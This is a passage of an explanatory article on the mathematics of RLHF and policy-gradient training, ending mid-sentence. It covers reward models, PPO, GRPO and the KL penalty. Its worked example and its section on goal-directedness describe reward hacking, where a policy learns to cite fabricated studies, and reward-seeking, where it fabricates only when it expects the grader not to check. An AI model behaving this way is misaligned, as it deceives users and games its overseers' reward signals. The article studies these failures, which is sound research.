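# Policy-gradient training against a learned reward: convergence, reward-model exploitation and goal-directed behaviour

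## What a reward-learning loop is

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts and receives a number, the reward, that grades the result. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that higher-graded behaviour becomes more likely. In chess the reward is easy to write down because the rules determine who won, but nobody has written a formula that grades how helpful an answer is or how well a kitchen has been cleaned. For such tasks, engineers often collect human judgements, train a second program to predict them, and use its predictions as a learned reward for training the agent.

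The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) used people's choices between short clips to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots with this method. OpenAI later used RLHF to build ChatGPT. Some reinforcement learning on language models doesn't use a learned reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes RLHF from training on "verifiable" rewards, where a program can check a mathematical answer or run the code.

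### The parts, in one running case

Suppose a language model is being trained as a chat assistant, and a user asks it why bread goes stale. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation, and here it is a neural network. If users ask the bread question many times, the policy will sometimes produce a vague answer, sometimes an accurate one, and occasionally a polished one that cites a nonexistent study.

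A *trajectory* is one recorded run of the policy, such as a robot's whole sequence of situations and actions or, for the chat assistant, the question and the complete answer. The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory, sometimes with later rewards discounted. In standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, the whole answer gets a single score with no discounting, so the return equals the reward. The answer also doesn't affect which question comes next, which makes the problem simpler than a game. Agents that work over many turns require the multi-step formulation again.

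The *policy dataset* consists of trajectories from the current or recent policies. Engineers draw from it both the batches that update the policy and the queries they send to human judges.

The *reward model* is a learned function that scores trajectories or outputs. For a chat assistant, it is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Its score is the *learned reward*. The *true reward* is the score that would reflect what the designers want, and for a real assistant nobody can compute it. The two can differ because the reward model mispredicts which answers the labellers prefer, especially when the answers are unlike any the labellers have compared. They can also differ because the labellers prefer something the designers do not want, such as an answer citing a fabricated study that takes ten minutes to check.

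In simulations, researchers use a larger "gold" model as a stand-in for the true reward, so they can measure how much the learned reward differs from it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label the answers of a policy with 410 million, and trained reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on those labels. This set-up exposes the reward model's prediction errors but not labellers' mistakes, because the gold model's labels count as correct by definition.

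### Fitting the reward model to comparisons

Labellers usually compare two answers instead of grading one. Comparisons are generally easier to supply than ratings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), though each one carries relatively little information: a plain choice between two answers yields at most one bit. To turn choices into scores, engineers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

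$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the accurate answer about bread scores 1 and the polished answer with the fabricated study scores 2, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, the reward model predicts that labellers will pick the polished answer about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the difference between two players' ratings in the same way to predict how often one beats the other.

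Fitting runs in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. Each comparison contributes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the labeller chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the polished answer and 1.31 if they pick the accurate one. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, widening some score gaps and narrowing others. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), this continues until the predicted win probabilities match the win rates in the data. If 90 labellers in 100 chose the polished answer, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

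Because the formula uses only the gaps between scores, adding 10 to every score for a question changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an arbitrary shift for each prompt (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). A score of 5 for an answer about bread and 3 for an answer about tax law do not show that the first answer is better. The formula also treats disagreement between labellers as noise around a single shared score, which fades as the gap grows. But people also make mistakes on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller responds at random. This caps the predicted preference at 95%, however large the gap.

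### The loop, step by step

A *reward-learning loop* alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy against it.

1. Sample. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and the answers join the policy dataset.
2. Get feedback. Labellers see pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
3. Refit the reward model to the comparisons.
4. Update the policy. The reward model scores fresh answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.
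5. Repeat from step 1 with the updated policy.

In step 4 the algorithm uses sampled trajectories to estimate the *policy gradient*, the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's expected reward fastest, and updates the policy in that direction. Roughly, the update makes an answer more probable if it scored above the policy's average for that prompt, and less probable if it scored below. The answer's score minus that average is its *advantage*. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because these methods cope with the reward changing during training.

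Such methods are typically *model-free*, meaning that they use no model of how the environment responds to actions. The term is easy to misread, since a model-free method can still have a reward model. (Chen and colleagues use it more strictly and count the reward function as part of the "model".)

Feedback is scarce, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes collecting it as a critical bottleneck. The steps of the loop therefore run at very different rates. In each round of the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then went through 6,000 optimisation steps against the resulting reward model, which stayed fixed throughout. A loop run this way is a series of periods in which the reward model is frozen. What happens within each period depends on *coverage*,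 which is how well the data used to fit the reward model represent the outputs the policy will later produce.

Many systems fitted the reward model only once. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, according to Lambert, the engineers tuned a model on roughly 10,000 example answers, fitted a reward model using comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues call training from a fixed set of comparisons offline RLHF, and training that keeps collecting new ones online RLHF. During reinforcement learning, the policy moves away from the answers the labellers saw, so a reward model fitted only once ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training data. Practice has shifted towards repeated rounds. Lambert reports five RLHF steps for Meta's Llama 2 and "many iterative rounds" for leading models by 2026.

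In each round of the loop, engineers can fit the reward model to only the newest comparisons, to all comparisons so far, or to a sample from every round. They can also restart the policy from its original checkpoint or continue from the latest one.

Engineers also commonly limit the drift directly, by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from a *reference policy*, a fixed policy that is usually the starting point. They measure the distance as a *KL divergence*. To estimate it, they sample answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a value of zero means the two policies give identical distributions of outputs.

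### Demonstrations and examples of success

Comparisons are one of several sources of data for the reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses recordings of people doing the task well, and infers a reward function that scores their behaviour highly. A common form assumes that the demonstrator produces a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of the trajectory's reward. Fitting then raises the scores of the demonstrated trajectories relative to those the policy produces, so no labeller has to choose between pairs. The mathematics is close to that of comparisons, and *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the two problems in a single framework. Inverse reinforcement learning is limited to tasks that somebody can perform.

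A reward model can also learn from goal examples, which show what success looks like without showing how to reach it. The model is then a classifier that estimates the probability that a trajectory has succeeded, and its examples of failure often come from the policy dataset. The nearest counterpart for language models is what Lambert and others call an outcome reward model. Engineers label each solution 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and train the model to predict the label. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, an output of 0.9 is an estimated chance of success, so engineers can compare outputs across problems. But the label depends only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer counts as a success.

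### Three meanings of "converge"

A claim that such a loop converges can mean that the parameters stop changing, that the learned reward reaches its maximum, or that the true reward reaches its maximum. The bread question shows how much these can differ. Suppose the reward model scores the vague answer 0, the accurate one 1 and the polished one with the fabricated study 2, while their true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, respectively. The table shows how a hypothetical policy's probabilities change during training.

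| | Vague | Accurate | Polished, fabricated study | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Midway | 13% | 63% | 24% | 1.11 | 1.50 | 0.7 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.9 |

By the end, the learned reward is at its maximum, so no further change to the policy can raise it. The true reward has fallen since midway and is now half of what an always-accurate policy would earn. The period from midway to the end, when learned reward still rises while true reward falls, is called *over-optimisation*. The final behaviour is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the learned or coded reward through behaviour the designers did not want.

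We can conclude little from the fact that the parameters have stopped changing. A shrinking step size can stop them at any point. They can also stop because the policy has narrowed to near-identical answers, none of which scores above the average. Wolf and colleagues warn that continuing from the latest policy round after round risks this sort of collapse. Conversely, if a loop keeps refitting its reward model, the policy's objective keeps changing, and the parameters may never settle even if the behaviour is fine. There is little dispute that policy-gradient training can raise the learned reward, though a KL penalty will keep it below its maximum.

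The dispute is mostly about the true reward, and collecting more comparisons does not necessarily resolve it. Zhu and colleagues showed that when the true reward is a linear function, the standard maximum-likelihood fit converges as data accumulate. They also showed that a policy trained on that fit can fail, while a pessimistic fit, which lowers its reward estimates for answers with little data, gives better policies under certain assumptions about coverage. The policy can fail even though the fit converges, because a fit that is accurate on average over the answers labellers compared can still overrate one they rarely saw.

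### Habits, goals and the two disputes

Behaviour is *goal-directed* if we can predict it well by assuming that the agent chooses its actions for their effect on some outcome. The outcome must be something other than the actions themselves. Otherwise, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out, every policy trivially maximises some function tailored to fit it.

There are two disputes about this loop. The first is whether new feedback corrects the reward model as the policy changes, so that the loop produces good behaviour, or whether the policy updates exploit the reward model's errors before feedback can remove them. The second is whether those updates give the agent a goal at all, or only strengthen habits that happened to score well. A policy that adds a fabricated study to every answer, whoever is grading, appears to be acting from habit. If it adds one only where it expects the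 grader to be impressed and not to check, it is *reward-seeking*, meaning that it conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

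## How one policy-gradient step changes the policy

Both disputes depend on how a training update changes the policy. The update rule follows from a few lines of calculus.

### Deriving the gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, τ for a trajectory, and *R*(τ) for the trajectory's return, which here comes from the reward model. Let *p*(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces τ. The expected reward *J* is the average return over all possible trajectories, weighted by probability:

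$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The reward model stays fixed during the update, so a change in θ alters the probabilities and leaves each trajectory's return alone:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, which has more possible answers than anyone could list. Sampling would help if the sum were an average over the policy's own trajectories, but for that each term needs a factor of *p*(τ). The derivative of the logarithm supplies it. Since ∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*, we can replace ∇*p* with *p* ∇log *p*:

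$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, call this the log-derivative trick, or the score-function estimator. ("Score" is a statistician's word for the gradient of a log-probability, and has nothing to do with the reward model's score.)

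A trajectory's probability is a product of two kinds of factor. The policy π chooses each action *a* in situation *s*, and the environment *P* determines what situation comes next:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero, and only the policy's terms are left:

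$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is why the method is model-free. A robot that learns to carry a glass of water needs no equation for how the water sloshes. The environment still affects the estimate through the samples, because it helps determine which trajectories occur and how well they score. *CriticSearch* (2025) shows the same cancellation in a language model that learns to use a search engine. Gradients pass through the reasoning, queries and final answer, which the policy wrote, while the training code masks out the text the search engine returned.

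Similarly, the formula uses the reward model's score but never its derivative, so a human rating or a software test result could replace the score without changing the algebra. The update also contains no information about why an answer scored well.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE, which stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, the update is the product of the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability. He proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that it is proportional to the gradient of expected reward when all parameters share one learning rate. A second theorem extended the result to episodes with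 many steps and a single reward at the end, as when a chat assistant writes an answer.

In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues put the result in a more general form in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Their policy gradient theorem is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

where *d*(*s*) measures how often the policy visits situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected return after taking action *a* there and then following the policy. One would expect a further term, because a change of policy also changes which situations the agent gets into. A robot that starts turning left will see different rooms. But the theorem contains no derivative of *d*. The *Q* values already account for what happens in the later situations, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient from the situations that the current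 policy visits.

### Baselines and advantages

Subtracting the same number *b* from every reward for a given prompt leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline *b* may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer. If it is the policy's average score for that prompt, reward minus baseline is the advantage.

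The choice of baseline matters because individual samples are noisy. Williams's analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline over another, although he reported a general belief that a running average of rewards worked better. Sutton and colleagues noted that the choice can substantially change the variance of the gradient estimate, and recommended using the best available estimate of the policy's expected return from each situation. Many algorithms train a second network, called a *value function* or critic, to supply that estimate.

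A baseline also cancels the arbitrary shift that comparisons leave in the scores for each prompt, which would otherwise affect every sampled update.

### One score spread over a whole answer

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Because the whole answer gets one score, the update multiplies the gradient for each token by the same advantage. If a 300-token answer about bread has an advantage of 0.69, the update reinforces every token and gives a comma the same weight of 0.69 as a word in the sentence that explains starch crystallisation.

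Williams described this as spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times, and found that the episodic version was especially slow. It still works because the updates average out over many samples. Commas appear in high-scoring and low-scoring answers alike, so the pushes on them roughly cancel, while a claim that appears mostly in high-scoring answers is consistently pushed upwards. Anything that reliably accompanies high scores gets the same push, whether or not it caused them.

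When rewards arrive during the trajectory, an algorithm can credit each action with only the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect earlier ones. A critic can also estimate how much the expected return rose or fell at each step, which gives each token its own advantage. Like the reward model, the critic is learned, so its estimates can be wrong.

### One step with numbers

We return to the bread question, labelling the vague answer A, the accurate one B and the polished one with the fabricated study C. Their learned rewards are still 0, 1 and 2, but the policy now gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The expected reward is 0.29 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.31.

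A neural network produces a raw number, a *logit*, for each option. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. To keep the example small, let each complete answer have its own logit. Raising the logit of answer *k* makes *k* more likely and everything else less likely, and the derivative of log π(*y*) with respect to that logit is 1 − π(*k*) if *y* is *k*, and −π(*k*) otherwise. Putting this into the gradient formula and averaging over the three answers gives

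$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=\pi(k)\,\big(r(k)-J\big)$$

where *z* is the logit and the bracket is the advantage. A step of size 1 adds these gradients to the logits.

| Answer | Probability | Learned reward | Advantage | Gradient | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vague | 0.70 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.217 | 0.607 |
| B, accurate | 0.29 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.200 | 0.382 |
| C, polished, fabricated study | 0.01 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.017 | 0.011 |

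The expected reward rises from 0.31 to 0.404, nearly all of it because probability moves from A to B. C has the highest score and an advantage more than twice B's, but its gradient is only about a twelfth of B's because its advantage is multiplied by its probability of 0.01. This small gradient delays learning C, which helps here because C has a lower true reward than B. It would delay learning C just as much if C were an excellent answer.

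The calculation above used the exact gradient, with C included, so this effect occurs even without the sampling problem that a rare answer like C will be missing from most batches. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derived the effect for a broader class of policies in which answers share features. In these policies, reinforcing one answer also changes the logits of similar answers. If B and C are both fluent paragraphs about starch, reinforcing B will also raise C's logit. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes exact gradients, so it is only a guide to what happens in a large network, where nearly all parameters serve many prompts and an update on the bread question can change answers about tax law.

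Real training relies on samples, so the steps vary widely. Suppose the algorithm draws a single answer and uses the exact baseline of 0.31. In 99 draws out of 100 it gets A or B, and C's probability stays near 1%. In the remaining draw it gets C, and one step of size 1 raises C's probability to 12%. The logit changes average out to the exact gradient, although no single draw produces that average change.

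### When a step can lower learned reward

If the parameters move along the exact gradient, the learned reward rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\nabla J\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The squared length of the gradient cannot be negative, so a small enough step along the exact gradient cannot lower the learned reward. In the example, the squared length is 0.217² + 0.200² + 0.017² ≈ 0.087, which predicts a rise from 0.31 to about 0.397. The learned reward actually rose to 0.404 because the slope changes over a step of size 1. This guarantee does not extend to the true reward, whose gradient may point in a different direction, as it does when C becomes the main source of improvement.

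A large step can overshoot. If each answer has its own logit, no exact gradient step, however large, takes the expected reward below its starting value, but this guarantee does not extend to networks with shared parameters. For example, a policy might have one parameter, θ, that controls length by giving short, medium and long answers logits of 0, θ and 2θ. Medium answers score 1 and the others score 0. At θ = −2 the policy gives medium answers 12% of the time, and the gradient points towards longer answers. Moving to θ = 0 raises the share of medium answers to 33%, but a step that lands on θ = 3 produces mostly long answers and reduces the share to 5%, lower than at the start.

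Sampling can produce a bad step even when the step is small. Suppose we add 10 to all three scores in the bread example, which changes no predicted preference, and remove the baseline. In 70% of draws, the sampled answer is A, which now scores 10, so the update makes A *more* likely. With a step size of 0.1, that update lowers the expected reward on the original scale from 0.31 to 0.20. The rarer draws of B and C make up for this on average, so the gradient estimate is still unbiased, but it is very noisy.

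An exact baseline removes most of that noise but doesn't prevent every bad step. Suppose training has reached probabilities of 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19, with an expected reward of 1.18, and the algorithm draws A. It correctly pushes A down, but in doing so it mainly pushes up whichever answer is already common. B therefore gains at the expense of C, and after a step of size 1 the expected reward falls to 1.10. Larger batches make such steps less likely.

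A run of unlucky steps can leave a policy stuck on a worse action. Williams discussed a simple two-action REINFORCE algorithm that always moves towards the better action on average but still has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. He compared it to a biased random walk with an absorbing barrier at each end. Once the policy stops selecting the better action, it gets no more samples of that action that could correct the error.

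### Reusing trajectories: PPO and GRPO

Generating long answers takes a lot of computing time, so engineers like to take several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the batch comes from a policy that no longer exists. The usual correction is an *importance ratio*, the probability of an answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it:

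$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho(y)\,A(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\big]$$

Here *A*(*y*) is the advantage of answer *y*. The old probabilities cancel, so samples from the old policy can be used to estimate the average under the new one. After the step in the example, B's ratio is 0.382 / 0.29 ≈ 1.32. The old batch contains too few copies of B for the new policy, so each copy is given a weight of 1.32 to compensate.

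The correction can only reweight answers that appear in the old batch. Ratios also multiply across an answer's tokens, so a ratio of 1.01 on each of 500 tokens gives a ratio of about 145 for the whole answer. Common methods for language models therefore apply the ratio token by token, which is far less noisy but no longer an exact correction.

Repeatedly maximising the reweighted objective on one batch causes another problem. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) warned that without a constraint it leads to an excessively large update, because the objective keeps improving as the ratios of good answers grow, however little evidence there is behind them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that the paper introduced, limits the incentive:

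$$L=\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and four cases are possible.

| Sampled answer | Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, already raised | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | No further push |
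| B, lowered by mistake | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | Push upwards continues |
| A, already lowered | −0.31 | 0.70 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.25 | No further push |
| A, raised by mistake | −0.31 | 1.30 | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.40 | Push downwards continues |

Where the clipped value is the minimum, a small change in the ratio does not change the objective, so the gradient is zero. Because the objective takes the minimum, clipping only removes the gradient that would push the ratio further in the direction the advantage favours. If the ratio has moved the other way, the gradient still pushes it back. Taking the minimum also makes the objective a lower bound on the unclipped one.

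Clipping does not guarantee that probability ratios stay within the clipping range. Every ratio equals 1 at the first update on a fresh batch, so clipping has no effect there, and in the example a single step of size 1 takes B's ratio past 1.2. Updates to other answers can also move a clipped answer's ratio further. A limit on ratios allows much smaller absolute changes in probability for rare answers. In the example, the incentive to raise an answer's probability ends at 0.348 for B and at 0.012 for C.

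*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lays out the whole iteration. The current policy collects a dataset, the algorithm estimates the advantages with the help of a value function, and an inner loop then updates the policy and the value function on that dataset. For a large language model, the value function is often another network about as big as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does away with it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer *i* is

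$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{SD}}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's score, *r̄* is the group's average score and SD is the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO then clips the probability ratios as PPO does. Lambert notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than earlier RLHF methods, because the algorithm relies entirely on comparing samples within each group.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the score differences within a group are. If a group of four contains three copies of A, each scoring 0, and one of B, scoring 1, B's advantage is 1.73 and each A's is −0.58. Replacing B with C, which scores 2, gives the same advantages. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 also give almost the same advantages, so noise in the reward model can drive an update as strongly as a real difference in quality.

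When all scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This often happens with pass-or-fail rewards, on problems the policy always or never solves. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) dealt with it by keeping a buffer of samples with nonzero advantages and updating only once there were enough for a batch. A reward model that outputs fine-grained numbers rarely produces exact ties, so training against it keeps updating the policy even when the answers barely differ.

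PPO and GRPO are both still in use. Shang and colleagues list them among the usual methods for language models, along with RLOO, a REINFORCE variant that computes each sample's baseline from the other samples for the same prompt.

### What goes wrong when the policy dataset is stale

Much of the recent work on GRPO is about training on old data. In a synchronous system, every processor waits for the slowest answer in the batch. An asynchronous system saves time by letting some machines keep generating answers while others update the policy, but the updates then use answers from earlier versions of the policy. *Align and Filter* (2026) distinguishes two sources of mismatch between the data and the current policy. The data may already be old when the update begins, and the policy moves further away with each update on the same data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time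 an answer spends being written from the time it waits in a queue. In its tests on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, admitting older answers slowed early learning.

Training on data that lags behind the policy can cause collapse as well as slower learning. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with GRPO and varied the lag. Training was stable with no lag, but reward and accuracy collapsed with lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates, at around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

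Xu and colleagues propose that training on stale data can collapse because the algorithm repeats changes it has already made to the policy. A stale batch doesn't reflect those changes, so the algorithm makes them again. Consecutive gradients were nearly perpendicular with fresh data but often lined up with stale data. In the run with a lag of 8, the alignment jumped at around step 180, some 40 steps before the collapse. Their remedy shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the overlap is too large. Runs with this remedy remained stable at large lags, which supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

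The step size matters as much as the lag, since ten small updates may move the policy less than one large one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the interval between synchronisations. Among runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was also roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. A long stretch of rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a run is stable, because a low learning rate may only have delayed the collapse.

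Importance ratios do not solve this completely. *COPC* (2026) points out that they correct each token's weight, but the token's advantage still depends on how the old policy continued from there. Suppose the old policy tended to follow "One study found" with an invented citation, and the current policy follows it with a real one. The stored advantage for that phrase still reflects the old policy's invented citations, and reweighting the phrase does not change that. In the paper's experiments with a search task, most of the asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, while a method that corrected both the weights and the advantages remained stable.

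These collapses differ from over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising. Song and colleagues scored the answers with a program instead of a reward model, and defined collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in that score, so the policy was getting worse on the reward it was training on. Both failures can occur in a reward-learning loop. The loop's stored scores can also be out of date if the reward model has changed since it graded them, but rescoring the answers is comparatively easy.

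### The KL penalty and its optimum

Clipping restrains the policy relative to its recent self. Over hundreds of batches the small permitted moves can add up to a long journey, and the KL penalty is meant to limit that total distance from the reference policy. With the penalty, the objective for a single prompt becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

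where β sets the price of each nat. Lambert notes that standard GRPO puts the penalty in the loss as a separate term, which is also its place in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Other implementations subtract it from the reward before computing advantages. Some training runs leave it out, and Shang and colleagues treat it as optional.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple formula. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

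$$\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Let *Z* be its sum, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

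The objective is then equal to β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the maximum is at π = π\*, the reference probability times the exponential of the reward over β, normalised. For the bread question, with the starting policy as the reference, the optimum looks like this:

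| β | A | B | C | Average learned reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.342 | 0.643 | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 4.59 |

An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its score. For any other answer, an error in the reward model changes the answer's weight exponentially. If the model overrates an answer by one point at β = 0.25, the answer's weight before normalisation is e⁴, or about 55, times too large. Whether the penalty keeps the true reward from falling therefore depends on β and on which answers the reward model misjudges.

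The optimum and the path to it also differ greatly in how much probability they give rare answers. At β = 0.25, the best policy under the penalised objective gives C 64% of the time, but the first gradient step raised C only from 1.0% to 1.1%. The increase was small because C started with a low probability, an effect that has no counterpart in the formula for the optimum. The penalty played no part, because its gradient is zero at the reference policy. A run that stops early can therefore leave C rare even though the objective favours it over every other answer.

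## The case that the loop converges on good behaviour

Optimists about the loop can cite theorems on whether training will reach the best policy under the penalised objective, and on whether that policy would earn a high true reward. The formula for the policy doesn't settle either question. The oldest theorems hold the reward fixed, as the loop does within each round. In later ones the policy collects fresh comparisons, and in the most recent the reward and the policy change together.

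### When the reward stays fixed

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that an idealised policy gradient converges to the highest expected reward any policy can reach, rather than getting stuck at a lower local maximum. The proof assumes that every action in every situation has its own logit, the gradients are exact, the steps are small, and training can start from any situation. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that the remaining shortfall after *t* steps is at most proportional to 1/*t*.

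We can see where the rate comes from with a single prompt. Let *y*\* be the highest-scoring answer and δ = *r*(*y*\*) − *J* the shortfall. The gradient for that answer's logit is π(*y*\*)δ, so the squared length of the whole gradient is at least π(*y*\*)²δ². If the probability of *y*\* never falls below some number *c*, then along the exact gradient

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=-\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\le -c^2\delta^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta(t)\le\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

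The gradient cannot vanish while a shortfall remains, so there are no suboptimal local maxima. But the bound is useful only if *c* is large enough. At *c* = 1%, the bound is 10,000/*t*. A 300-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. With *c* that small, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything within a feasible training run.

In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021), Li, Wei and colleagues constructed a problem with at most three actions in each situation. Even with exact gradients, the number of training steps needed grows faster than exponentially with the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards matter. The delay builds up because the policy has to learn later situations first. Until it acts well in those, the best action in an earlier situation looks poor, so training makes that action rarer,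 and it then takes longer to recover. Because the construction needs a long chain of decisions, it is more worrying for agents that work over many turns than for a chat assistant whose whole answer counts as one action.

Regularisation helps. Mei and colleagues also showed that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, makes the gap shrink by a constant factor at each step. The KL penalty is an entropy bonus in disguise:

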